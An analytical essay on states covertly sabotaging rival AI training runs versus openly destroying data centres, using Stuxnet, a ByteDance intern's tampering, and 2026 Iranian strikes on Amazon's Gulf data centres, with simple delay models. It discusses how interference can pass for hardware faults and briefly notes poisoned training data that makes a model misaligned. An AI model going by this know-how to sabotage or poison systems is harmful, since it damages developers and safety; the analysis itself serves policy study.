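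In 2007 the third party was the United States, which was friendly and agreed to wait, but had its own aims in North Korea and a Congress to answer to. Third parties can also have their own reasons to stay silent. Carson and Allison Carnegie found that American governments have kept quiet about some countries' nuclear programs, fearing that publicity would lead other states to doubt that anyone was obeying the rules and to start their own programs. An ally that discovered sabotage of an AI project might similarly worry that revealing the sabotage would encourage others to try it.

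The game leaves out two things that mattered in Syria. A victim can deny what a third party reveals, as Assad did. Publicity also does less harm as people lose interest. If the harm to the victim drops from 5 to 2, the victim gains 1 by ending its silence and accusing the attacker.

### Victims that go public

China and the United States regularly accuse each other of hacking. In April 2025 police in the Chinese city of Harbin named three people as agents of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. They accused the three of attacking important infrastructure in the province and the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted in February. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time. The ministry dated that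 campaign to between 2022 and 2024, and it had waited more than a year after the last intrusion it described before making the accusation.

American officials have also accused Chinese state hackers of gaining access to American power, water and transport systems, in a campaign known as Volt Typhoon, so they could disrupt them in a future conflict. They blame another group, Salt Typhoon, for spying through telephone companies. In March 2025 the Justice Department charged 12 Chinese nationals, including two police officers, over a separate series of intrusions. Beijing denies responsibility for such attacks.

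These cases differ from the conditions that favour silence. The accusations described theft and unauthorised access, with no deaths or visible destruction, so neither government faced much pressure to respond militarily. If the victim in the game loses only 1 point from publicity and still gains 3 from an accusation, it does better by speaking. Going public also let Chinese officials show that they had caught the intruders and answer American charges. They might not announce an attack that had wrecked an important project, and nobody can count the intrusions that either government has found and kept secret.

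### Secret and famous AI programs

If the sabotaged AI program is secret, the victim has an extra reason to hide the attack, since an accusation would reveal that the program exists and perhaps where it is and how far it has got. This would not be a confession of wrongdoing, because there is no AI treaty comparable to Syria's nuclear obligations, but rivals could speed up their own work or attack again. Suppose that revealing the program lowers the victim's payoff in the game by another 4 points, whoever reveals it. The victim then gets −6 if it accuses the attacker and −11 if it stays silent and the attack is exposed. As long as the attacker also keeps quiet, the victim prefers silence if the chance of a leak is below 6/11, or about 55 per cent. A leak is also less likely when few people know about the program.

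This makes a secret program a tempting target for an attacker that fears publicity, although the officials who know about it could still retaliate in secret. The attacker might also overestimate the damage, because the victim could have saved a copy of the model's weights at another site, just as Assad kept his uranium.

The public already knows that a famous AI program exists, so hiding an attack would not keep the program secret. Investors and journalists would notice if a promised model failed to appear, and hundreds of employees might know why. Companies may also have a legal duty to disclose an attack. These conditions make a leak more likely and give the victim a reason to disclose the attack first, as Hugging Face did when it announced its break-in before it knew who was responsible. A laboratory that had fallen behind might even want to blame a foreign power, and that motive would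 make its accusation harder to believe.

A project's fame also makes damage to it more embarrassing. If an attacker ruined a training run that China's leaders had presented as a national achievement, the leaders might admit the intrusion but lie about the harm. Syria did something similar, and Iran at first played down the damage from Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked its uranium centrifuges. A partial admission would explain whatever outsiders had already noticed and make a restrained response look reasonable. The attacker would learn that the intrusion had been found, but not how many months of work it had destroyed.

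## Slow degradation compared with open destruction

Covert degradation is hidden interference that slows an AI project or worsens its results without visible destruction. Open destruction means wrecking a data centre in plain view and admitting it. Some attacks fall in between. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists unattributed sabotage of data centres, including blowing them up, which would leave visible damage but no known attacker. Comparing the two extremes still shows most clearly what a government gives up by choosing one over the other.

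| | Covert degradation | Open destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | None directly | Workers on site, and more people if the site is near a city |
| Reversibility | The developer can return to an earlier saved version, if it knows that something is wrong | Rebuilding is slow, but copies of the weights stored elsewhere survive |
| Certainty of effect | Low | High for the building, lower for the program |
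| Speed | Weeks or months | Minutes |
| Chance of being noticed | Uncertain, and perhaps low for months | Close to certain |
| Chance of being traced | Low until someone notices, then dependent on records and intelligence | Certain, because the attacker admits it |
| Evidence of limited aims | None before discovery and little afterwards | Some, if the attacker hits one isolated site and says it will stop there |

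Slow degradation is clearly less provocative than open destruction in terms of casualties and visibility. The survey experiments suggest that people are less eager to retaliate when nobody dies or the culprit is in doubt. Delaney adds that governments have got used to cyberattacks, while a strike on a rival's civilian AI projects would go far beyond accepted conduct.

How many people a strike kills depends partly on where the victim chose to build its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend putting large ones in remote places, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, and Delaney suggests the same to readers who favour MAIM. But few governments would want to make their own data centres more acceptable targets.

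Hidden interference takes weeks or months to add up, so a government that learns late that its rival is close to finishing may see a strike as its only remaining option. If the government had relied on hidden interference until then, the rival could see the strike as the first hostile act of the contest.

Slow degradation weakens one of the more reassuring arguments about the escalation ladder. Delaney expects an attacker to begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would show the victim where the attacker's red lines are and leave time to negotiate. But these early steps serve as a warning only if the victim recognises them as attacks, and a developer might mistake six months of interference for bad luck.

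Open destruction can send a clearer message because the attacker can name its target, explain its reason and promise to stop. However, Delaney points out that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the victim may see an attack as more escalatory than the attacker intended. If the armed forces also used the destroyed data centre, the government might not believe that the attacker was targeting only a training run.

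### Why training gives cover

Large training runs often go wrong without sabotage. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, a 2025 paper on the Chinese company's systems, describes failures as prevalent now that developers train language models on tens of thousands of chips. Some runs stop with an error, some hang, and some produce nonsensical numbers.

The size of the run explains much of this. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip fails on average once in ten years. A cluster of 20,000 such chips would have a failure about every four and a half hours, or roughly 330 in a 60-day run. A saboteur who caused ten more would add 3 per cent to the total.

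Sabotage that delays a training run can pass for a hardware fault, and sabotage that weakens the model without delaying the run can pass for the normal unpredictability of training. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that training runs are non-deterministic, so repeating a run with the same settings may produce a different model, and that their outcomes are hard to predict even without bugs. A weak result could come from poor data, an unlucky design choice or an attack. They conclude that some hidden attacks could severely disrupt a project with "minimal diplomatic fallout".

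That conclusion holds only while the attack stays hidden. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly. Secrecy makes this hard to achieve, because an attack that looks like a hardware fault is easy to misread.

Developers do, however, have ways to notice slow degradation. They keep detailed logs, and they save and test copies of the model throughout training. They also train smaller models first to estimate roughly how a large one should perform. A run that falls well short of the forecast will prompt an investigation, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden may have to settle for modest damage. Because every lost day costs money, companies have a commercial reason to get better at diagnosing faults even if they aren't worried about sabotage.

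The same commercial pressure can help a saboteur. Engineers want to get an expensive run going again, and the quickest way is often to replace a machine or restart from a saved copy without finding out what went wrong. If the problem then goes away, they may never learn its cause.

### An intern at ByteDance

In 2024 an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, interfered with model training. The intern, Tian Keyu, has since admitted disrupting a colleague's experiments. He had legitimate access and a workplace grievance. Nobody has suggested that a government was involved, but the case gives some idea of how sabotage looks to its victims.

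Accounts give at least three versions of how long the interference at ByteDance lasted. ifeng Tech's *Start-up of Tian Keyu, the Intern ByteDance Dismissed, Valued at $200 Million* (2026) compares two of them. Tian says he intervened about five times in roughly ten days because another intern had been shutting down other people's programs. Former colleagues, three of whom signed their names, say in a privately circulated document that the interference affected two projects over four months. ByteDance dated the interference to June and July, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024).

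The colleagues describe how hard it is to tell a fault from an attack. When a few machines out of many misbehaved, they could not quickly tell whether the cause was the hardware, the data, the settings or the training code. The failures did not recur reliably, and if a run recovered after the team changed something, nobody could be sure that the change had fixed it.

The team discovered the tampering by chance on 30 July 2024, while investigating another abnormal run. Someone had altered software on one machine, and the login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The next day the team found suspicious files in Tian's directory. By this account, the team took months to notice the sabotage and about a day to find a suspect. A foreign intelligence service would be harder to trace, since investigators would have to link the account that made the changes to the government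 behind it.

The public heard about it eleven weeks later. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August but made a statement only in October, after a report had spread on the messaging service WeChat, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024). By then, social media posts had cited more than 8,000 advanced chips and tens of millions of dollars in losses, as Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*, put the damage at $10 million in the headline. ByteDance called the online figures exaggerated and said that its commercial projects and large language models were unaffected.

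ByteDance then sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The court awarded 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. ifeng Tech's *Intern Dismissed by ByteDance Raises Nearly $30 Million for AI Start-up* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that he also forfeited all his wages. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026. The award was for breach of contract, so it does not measure the damage. The other figures range from the $1.1 million ByteDance claimed to the tens of millions in the social media posts. A rival government would have to judge the effect without the company's records.

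This one case may not generalize to a frontier laboratory. The first project the colleagues mention used no more than 100 chips, and the team had no particular reason to expect sabotage. A developer watching for foreign spies might have noticed sooner, while a professional saboteur might have gone undetected for longer.

Even when the damage is obvious, intent can be hard to establish. In September 2024 an engineer at another Beijing company wiped its AI data from the servers, halting its AI development, then insisted it was a mistake. According to Beijing News's *Programmer Maliciously Deletes Company's Core AI Data to Do Private Work* (2026), prosecutors used evidence including chats on his phone to show that he had acted deliberately, and a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison. A government that suspects a foreign agency usually can't seize a suspect's phone to get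 such evidence.

### The attacker may not know whether it worked

A government that bombs a data centre can see the damage in satellite pictures the next day, though it may not know whether copies of the model survived elsewhere. If it interferes with training instead, it may have to judge its success from when the rival releases a model and how good that model seems.

Release delays are poor evidence of whether sabotage worked. Suppose, using invented figures, that the attacker thinks there is an even chance that its sabotage damaged the rival's model. A damaged model comes out late 80 per cent of the time, and an undamaged one 40 per cent of the time, because ordinary problems cause delays too. If the model is late, the chance that the sabotage worked rises only from 50 to 67 per cent. If it is on time, the chance is still 25 per cent. The ordinary failures that make the sabotage hard for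 the victim to detect also make it hard for the attacker to tell whether it worked.

Spies inside the project could tell the attacker more. Tian's former colleagues say he took part in meetings about the unexplained faults, so he could hear what the team thought was causing them. A foreign government would need someone in a similar position, and every additional source increases the risk of discovery.

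An attacker that can't measure its success may make one of two serious mistakes. It may assume that the interference failed and move on to something more destructive when the rival's project was already in trouble, or it may assume that the interference worked and relax while the rival catches up. The first mistake creates the greater risk of escalation, because the attacker would be running the risks of a strike to stop a project it had already stopped.

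### Innocent failures and false accusations

Once governments believe that rivals sabotage training runs, they can explain any failure as sabotage. How readily they accept that explanation may depend more on their suspicions than on what their engineers find.

Suppose officials believe that a rival sabotages one in 20 of their country's large training runs. Suppose also that 80 per cent of sabotaged runs give disappointing results, compared with 30 per cent of untouched runs. After a disappointing run, the officials should put the chance of sabotage at about 12 per cent. If they come to believe during a diplomatic crisis that the rival sabotages one run in four, they should put the chance at about 47 per cent after the same result, even though their engineers have found nothing new.

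People inside a project may also prefer to attribute a failure to an attack, since that spares them the blame for a bad design. A guilty person can also accuse someone else. ByteDance insiders told the same Chinese site in July 2026 that Tian had at first denied responsibility and blamed other interns.

A state falsely accused of sabotage would find it hard to clear itself, because a guilty state would also deny the charge and the innocent one could not prove its innocence without opening its intelligence files. If a state expects to be blamed whenever a rival's training run fails, it also has less to lose by carrying out real sabotage. Open destruction, such as a missile strike, does not cause this confusion because it is clearly an attack and not a software bug.

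### Damage to safety rather than ability

An attacker trying to make a model less capable may make it less safe instead. Developers train models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests as well as to do difficult tasks, and hidden interference could damage that safety training while leaving the model's abilities largely intact. Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, so that it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

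Slow degradation, unlike bombing a data centre, could leave a rival with a model about as powerful as before but harder to control, and its developers might not know. A government that attacked because it feared the rival might lose control of its AI would then have made that more likely.

Delay could also reduce safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that countries racing to build AGI have to be willing to give up some safety for speed. A developer that loses several months to slow degradation, and thinks it has simply fallen behind, may cut its tests short to catch up. Open destruction could lead to the same haste during rebuilding, but the government would at least know why it was behind.

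A government that discovered the interference might still distrust the model. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in American models, or merely claim to have done so, and that the United States might then be unwilling to trust its own AI for sensitive work. Such distrust could help the attacker, since AI gives a military advantage only if armed forces are willing to use it. But a government that had already built these models into its defences might fear that the attacker could disable them in a war. It would then have to treat a hidden attack on one training run as a possible threat to its armed forces, which is a much stronger reason to escalate than a late or disappointing model.

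## How much delay covert sabotage can buy

The best-documented case of states secretly slowing a rival's technical project is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas to concentrate the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Iran ran thousands of them at a plant in Natanz and said it wanted fuel for power stations, while the United States and Israel feared it wanted a bomb. Officials have told journalists that those two governments were responsible for the worm.

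*Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) uses those accounts to reconstruct the aims of the attacks. Vice-President Dick Cheney favoured air strikes on Natanz, but the defence secretary, Robert Gates, persuaded President Bush not to start a third war in a Muslim country. The worm gave Bush an option between bombing and doing nothing. Barack Obama later sped up the attacks, partly to put off an Israeli strike. He told aides that if the attacks failed, Israel might bomb Iran before sanctions and diplomacy had time to work.

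The planners also wanted to discourage Iran's engineers. The worm broke centrifuges while the monitoring instruments showed nothing wrong, so that the Iranians would blame bad parts or their own incompetence. One participant said the idea was "to string it out as long as possible", since wholesale destruction would have revealed the sabotage. An early version of the worm, active by late 2007, affected only a third of the machines in one section of the plant. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), it could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious.

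### What Iran lost at Natanz

Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred this from international inspectors' quarterly reports. Iran had installed 8,692 centrifuges by November 2009, so it lost more than a tenth of them within a few months. Up to 10 per cent broke in an ordinary year, which helps explain why the operators did not immediately suspect an attack.

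The evidence that Stuxnet caused the centrifuge losses is good but indirect. Albright and his co-authors considered whether Iran had built a bad batch, but argued that defective machines should have failed sooner. They also found that the plant's output of enriched uranium rose while the centrifuges were breaking. Output stayed well below what the machines were designed to produce, so Iran may still have missed its targets.

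A security company in Belarus found the worm in mid-2010, after it had spread to computers outside Iran. The political scientist Jon Lindsay traces the first public notice to a post on a security forum on 12 July. In mid-November Iran briefly stopped enriching uranium at Natanz without saying why, possibly to clear the worm from its computers. Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said on 23 November that a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites more than a year earlier but that Iranian vigilance had kept it from doing any harm. Within a week President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that it had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". The inspectors' figures implied much more damage than either man described.

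Iran recovered quickly from Stuxnet. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) describes hundreds of replacement centrifuges arriving at the plant, although sanctions barred Iran from buying nuclear equipment abroad. The plant's designers had expected frequent breakages and made the centrifuges easy to swap.

### Two years, a few months or less than nothing

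Estimates of the delay differ widely, partly because they measure different things. According to *Stuxnet*, an essay in Inquiries Journal, American officials claimed that Stuxnet had delayed an Iranian bomb by 18 months to two years, though they had an obvious interest in a high figure. Vićić, Davis and Mehta put the disruption to enrichment at less than a year.

In a February 2011 update quoted in Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), Albright's institute judged that the worm had delayed the plant's expansion but "did not stop it or even delay" the build-up of low-enriched uranium. The institute also estimated, according to the Iran Times, that Iran had enough materials to build only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type in total. Iran had about 9,000 in place and had already broken roughly 1,000 in normal use, so losing another 1,000 to the worm left it with materials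 for between 1,000 and 4,000 more.

Lindsay thinks Stuxnet produced "only a temporary slow-down" in the rate of enrichment at best. The Cato Institute, which quotes him, adds that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of damage circumstantial and argues that the attack may have left Iran better off. According to Physics Today's summary of her reasoning, *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran’s nuclear program* (2013), the worm revealed weaknesses that Iran would otherwise have missed, and Iran afterwards ran more centrifuges and enriched uranium to higher levels.

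Barzashka's figures rule out a large fall in output, but they don't show that the worm helped Iran. Iran was already expanding the plant and might have expanded it faster without the attack. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, found that monthly output had risen to about 150 kilograms, but that Iran needed disproportionately more machines to produce it. The most defensible estimate is that the attack delayed the plant's expansion by some months and the growth of the uranium stock little or not at all. The effect of sabotage on an AI project would raise the same measurement problem, because sabotage could ruin many chips without changing when the developer finishes a model.

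### Making the victim doubt itself

Stuxnet could also have delayed Iran's nuclear program by persuading the country's leaders that their scientists would never succeed. Vićić and her co-authors built a formal model of this effect. In it, a government works on a project under threat of sanctions and judges its chance of success by its results. Hidden sabotage makes those results look worse than they otherwise would, so the government may give up on a project that would have worked.

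Suppose a project's results suggest a 30 per cent chance of success, and any sabotage has halved that figure from 60 per cent. Because of sanctions, the project is worth continuing only if the chance of success is above 40 per cent. Officials who think there is a one-in-five chance of sabotage will estimate their chance of success at 36 per cent (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60) and give up. If they think the chance of sabotage is more than one in three, their estimate passes 40 per cent and they carry on. If they are certain of sabotage, it no longer discourages them. The attacker still has to continue the sabotage, because a government that expects it will be overconfident if it sees undistorted results.

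Vićić and colleagues suggest that Stuxnet helped bring Iran to the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement, though they accept that nobody can know what would have happened without it. Sanctions were tightening in the same years and could also explain why Iran negotiated. The prediction about expected sabotage has better support. Iran fired scientists over the early failures at Natanz, but it immediately blamed Israel when a fire broke out there in 2020. After a series of failed missile tests, North Korea's leader reportedly ordered an investigation into American sabotage, and he publicly honoured his engineers rather than punishing them. Experts disagree about whether the tests were sabotaged.

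AI developers would be hard to discourage in this way. A laboratory whose model disappoints can usually see that a competitor has trained a better one, so it knows the task is possible. Most of the delay would therefore have to come from the damage and the work of finding and repairing it.

### A simple model of delay

Suppose that hidden interference cuts a project's progress by a fraction *f*, the victim discovers it at a rate of λ per month, the project has *T* months left, and discovery costs *r* months of investigation and repair. The interference stops once the victim discovers it. The expected delay in months is then

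*f*(1 − e^(−λ*T*))/λ + *r*(1 − e^(−λ*T*))

The first term is the loss of speed multiplied by the average time the interference lasts before the victim finds it or the project ends. The second is the repair time multiplied by the chance that the victim finds the interference before the project ends.

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the formula behaves. Suppose the interference slows work by a tenth (*f* = 0.1), discovery takes four months on average (λ = 0.25), and repairs take one month (*r* = 1). The expected delay is about 1.3 months if the project has a year left, and about 0.55 months, or a little over two weeks, if it has two months left.

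Only 0.38 of the 1.3 months of delay comes from the hidden slowing. The other 0.95 is repair, which begins when the victim learns of the attack and secrecy stops protecting the attacker. This is a problem for a government that chose sabotage to avoid a confrontation. With two months left, interference that nobody finds delays the victim by only six days, while interference that the victim finds at once delays it by a month. An attacker who wants both secrecy and a long delay has to start early, before it can be sure that the rival's project is dangerous.

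Harsher sabotage does more harm each month, but the victim is likely to notice it sooner. In the table, harsher sabotage is discovered sooner, and repairs always take one month.

| Interference | Average time to discovery | Delay with 12 months left | Delay with 2 months left | Chance of discovery within 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows work by 5% | 20 months | 0.9 months | 0.2 months | 10% |
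| Slows work by 10% | 4 months | 1.3 months | 0.55 months | 39% |
| Slows work by 30% | 1 month | 1.3 months | 1.1 months | 86% |

With a year left, tripling the force of the attack gains nothing, because the victim stops it much sooner. The hidden part of the delay can't exceed *f*/λ, so if the discovery rate λ rises in proportion to the damage *f*, extra force doesn't raise that limit. With only two months left, harsher sabotage doubles the delay, but the victim will almost certainly discover it. A government that acts late would therefore be tempted to use harsher sabotage, even though it is the hardest kind to hide.

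The formula probably understates the delay in one respect. It assumes that repairs take the same time however long the interference lasted. But a developer that can't tell which of its saved models are sound may discard all its work since the intrusion began. In the first example, that would raise the expected delay with a year left from 1.3 months to about 4.2. With two months left, the delay would rise only to about 0.9 months, because there would be less work to discard. Discarding work it no longer trusts could then delay the developer more than the interference itself.

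Nobody knows how quickly a victim would notice covert sabotage. Stuxnet ran for at least a year before outsiders identified it, while the ByteDance team took between about ten days and four months to notice, depending on which account is right. These cases may not be typical, because researchers can study only the operations that somebody found.

### Shorter projects and narrower leads

Faster AI progress leaves less time for gradual damage to build up, but it can also make each lost month matter more. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, put China about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025. A delay of 1.3 months to the American side would remove a little over a fifth of that lead. If the two countries were only two months apart, even a delay of 0.55 months would remove more than a quarter of the lead. To judge how much it would gain from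 sabotage, a government would need an up-to-date estimate of the gap, and it would have to subtract any delay that its rival's sabotage was causing to its own projects.

A month of delay may also come to mean more lost progress. Suppose that AI made AI research five times as fast, so that a year's work took 2.4 months. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected delay would fall from 1.3 months to about 0.6. But in those 0.6 months the victim could have made as much progress as used to take more than three months, so it would lose more than twice as much as before. If AI also made the victim five times faster at finding and repairing the interference, the loss would go back to 1.3 months of progress at the old speed. The loss therefore depends heavily on whether AI speeds up investigation and repair as much as it speeds up research.

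Critics and supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction also disagree about how much time rivals would have to disrupt the most dangerous stage of AI development. For Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, the main worry is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers. The first country to reach this stage might turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks the recursion could be over in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time to act.

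Under the first example's assumptions, sabotage would delay the victim by about five days on average if it began with two weeks left, and by about 1.1 months if it began with six months left. Slow interference would therefore be nearly useless on Abecassis's timing but could achieve something on Hendrycks and Khoja's, though having "plenty of time" to act doesn't guarantee a long delay. The attacker would also need access to the project before the recursion started, since intelligence services can't count on getting in within a few weeks.

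A month's delay is worth much less if the country that loses the race to AGI can catch up afterwards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like Stokes, doubt that the first country to build AGI would necessarily dominate the others. A state that agreed with them would have little reason to risk a confrontation to delay a rival by a few weeks.

### Would the project stay delayed?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would hold an AI project back for long. Cyberattacks might not stop the work completely, and a developer could rebuild a ruined data centre or move its training to another site. Like Barnett and Scher, they think training spread across several sites would be harder to disrupt. They also think a determined military program could put its computers underground. They contrast sabotage with nuclear retaliation, which both sides can be confident would be devastating.

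Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these escape routes are difficult. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers can't easily bury them. The supply chains for advanced chips are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. They also describe security at most laboratories as remarkably lax, and argue that fixing all this would take time and effort that a developer needs for the race. They conclude that sabotage can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence.

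The two sides are partly discussing different attacks. Rebuilding and relocation are responses to destruction, and a data centre's heat matters to someone planning to bomb it. Wildeford and Delaney are right that a developer could rebuild, but replacing buildings and chips takes a long time, so this is a weak objection to the claim that destruction causes delay. The developer's ability to recover is a stronger objection to hidden interference, which leaves the chips intact and lets the developer resume work as soon as it finds the fault.

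Hendrycks and Khoja's point about the burden of security also applies to hidden interference, whether or not the attack succeeds. If fear of sabotage led a developer to adopt checks that slowed its work by 3 per cent, it would lose 0.36 months over a year, almost as much as the 0.38 months lost to hidden slowing in the first example. But developers have other reasons to tighten security, such as thieves and criminals, and a saboteur has less to gain from a laboratory that has already done so. Hendrycks and Khoja made their argument about lax security in September 2025, and any improvement since then weakens it.

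Delaney later estimated about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he saw about a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Together, these imply roughly a 25 per cent chance that the threat of sabotage slows AI development by six months or more. These estimates are one analyst's judgements, and they cover cyberattacks, missile strikes and even nuclear strikes. For the hidden interference in the first example to cause a six-month delay, repairs would have to take about six months rather than one.

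Spare data centres shorten repairs. If a developer could move a damaged run to another site within a week, *r* would fall to about a quarter of a month, and the expected delay in the first example would fall from 1.3 months to about 0.6. Better monitoring does little by itself. If the developer found the interference after one month on average instead of four, but repairs still took a month, the delay would fall only to 1.1 months. Doing both would reduce it to about 0.35 months. Natanz made quick replacements but lacked the monitoring, and its output still kept rising.

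A sabotaged laboratory might also copy someone else's work. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model's weights if it wanted to. If an American operation set a Chinese laboratory back three months, but Chinese spies could obtain a comparable American model within a month, the operation would gain the United States only about a month. Delaney adds that China might still struggle to compete with a stolen model because it has less computing power. The stolen model would make up for the lost training, but China would still need enough chips to run millions of copies or train the next model.

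## Why attacks on privately owned data centres are hard to keep secret

Two governments can hide an attack together only if they control the information about it. In the Korean air war, the American and Soviet governments mostly did, because the pilots were under military orders and the best evidence was intercepted radio traffic that few officials ever saw. When a company owns the target, secrecy depends on people who don't work for either government and may have reasons to talk.

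How many outsiders notice depends on the attack. If a saboteur makes a model slightly worse, perhaps only the company's engineers and a security firm they hire will see the evidence. If the attack stops the machines, customers who rent computing power in the same buildings may lose their own services within minutes. The power utility also sees a sudden drop in demand, though it can't tell sabotage from a failed cooling system. If part of the building burns, anyone who can get satellite images can check the roof for damage.

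Insurers learn of an attack when the company makes a claim, and they have a financial reason to ask whether a state was behind it, since many policies exclude acts of war. After NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that Western governments blamed on Russia, the drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war, and the two sides litigated this in the New Jersey courts for years. A similar claim over a wrecked data centre could put the attacker's identity before a judge even if both governments wanted to keep it secret.

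Security firms gain customers by publishing what they find. In 2013 the American company Mandiant traced a long hacking campaign to a unit of the Chinese army, fifteen months before US prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers. Another American firm, FireEye, uncovered the SolarWinds operation in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools. Such firms can misidentify the attacker, but their public accusations still put pressure on governments to respond.

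An attack is more likely to leak as more people know about it. If each person who knows has a 0.3 per cent chance of revealing it during the months that matter, the chance of a leak is about 3 per cent with ten people and about 45 per cent with 200. In the game of silence between attacker and victim, the victim did better to accuse at once if the chance of a leak was above about 29 per cent, which happens here with only about 110 people. The figures are invented, and real leaks are not independent of one another, but a large AI company could easily have 110 people working on a damaged project.

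### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 give some idea of how information about such attacks gets out. Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* says Reuters described the first as the earliest known case of military action disrupting a big American technology company's data centre. Because Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, the attacks can't show whether a secret one would have leaked, but they do show what a company and several governments disclosed and how quickly.

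Customers began reporting outages on 1 March. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced that "objects" had struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates at about 4.30 that morning, Pacific time, and started a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* adds that Amazon would not at first confirm an Iranian attack. AWS named the cause at 4.19 the next afternoon, about 36 hours after the strike. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026) records its statement that drones had hit two of its sites in the Emirates and that another strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. On 4 March the Revolutionary Guards claimed the strike on the Bahrain site, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*.

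Amazon said less about later attacks. When drone activity disrupted its Bahrain operation again in late March, Reuters reported it first, and w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) notes that the AWS status page did not list a new event. At the start of April, Bahrain's interior ministry said crews were fighting a fire at "a facility of a company" after an Iranian attack. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that the ministry did not name the company and that Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike. Pattanaik's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026) says an unnamed source told the Financial Times that the site was Amazon's.

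In July Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that neither Amazon nor officials in Bahrain or the United States would confirm it. Amazon's Bahrain region was already offline, so an outage could not show whether the claim was true.

The first strike became public the day it happened, but outsiders did not learn of the permanent data losses for six months. On 15 September, AWS said that it could not recover data stored only in its Bahrain region or in one of its three zones in the Emirates (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*).

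Amazon had to speak early because it needed its customers to move their work elsewhere, which a developer training its own model would not need to do. Even a cloud company might hide a smaller loss. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes Mike Chapple, an information technology professor, as saying that Amazon generally arranges its services so that losing one data centre has little effect. Other sites take over, and customers may not notice.

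### How governments reacted in the Gulf

The Gulf governments admitted that Iran was attacking them but restricted what people could show of it. Emirati forces published counts of incoming missiles and drones. All six Gulf monarchies banned people from filming the attacks, sharing footage or commenting on it, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' report *Criminalizing Truth* (2026). Qatar arrested 313 people, and the Emirati attorney general ordered fast trials for 35. Amnesty International found that some of those arrested in the region had posted footage of damage from projectiles.

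The US government asked all satellite companies to withhold images of the conflict zone indefinitely, and Shakil (2026) reported on 4 April that Planet Labs, a Californian company, had agreed. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, compliance was voluntary, and Planet withheld images going back to 8 March. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the US military, which runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, did not say whether the first strikes had affected its work.

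The American request for these restrictions could stop an American company from releasing images, but not the European Space Agency or Iran, the attacker. Iran published its own detailed satellite pictures of damage at two Amazon sites in Bahrain. Bloomberg then checked images from a European satellite system, and OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* reports that the images showed damage at both sites, though not how much.

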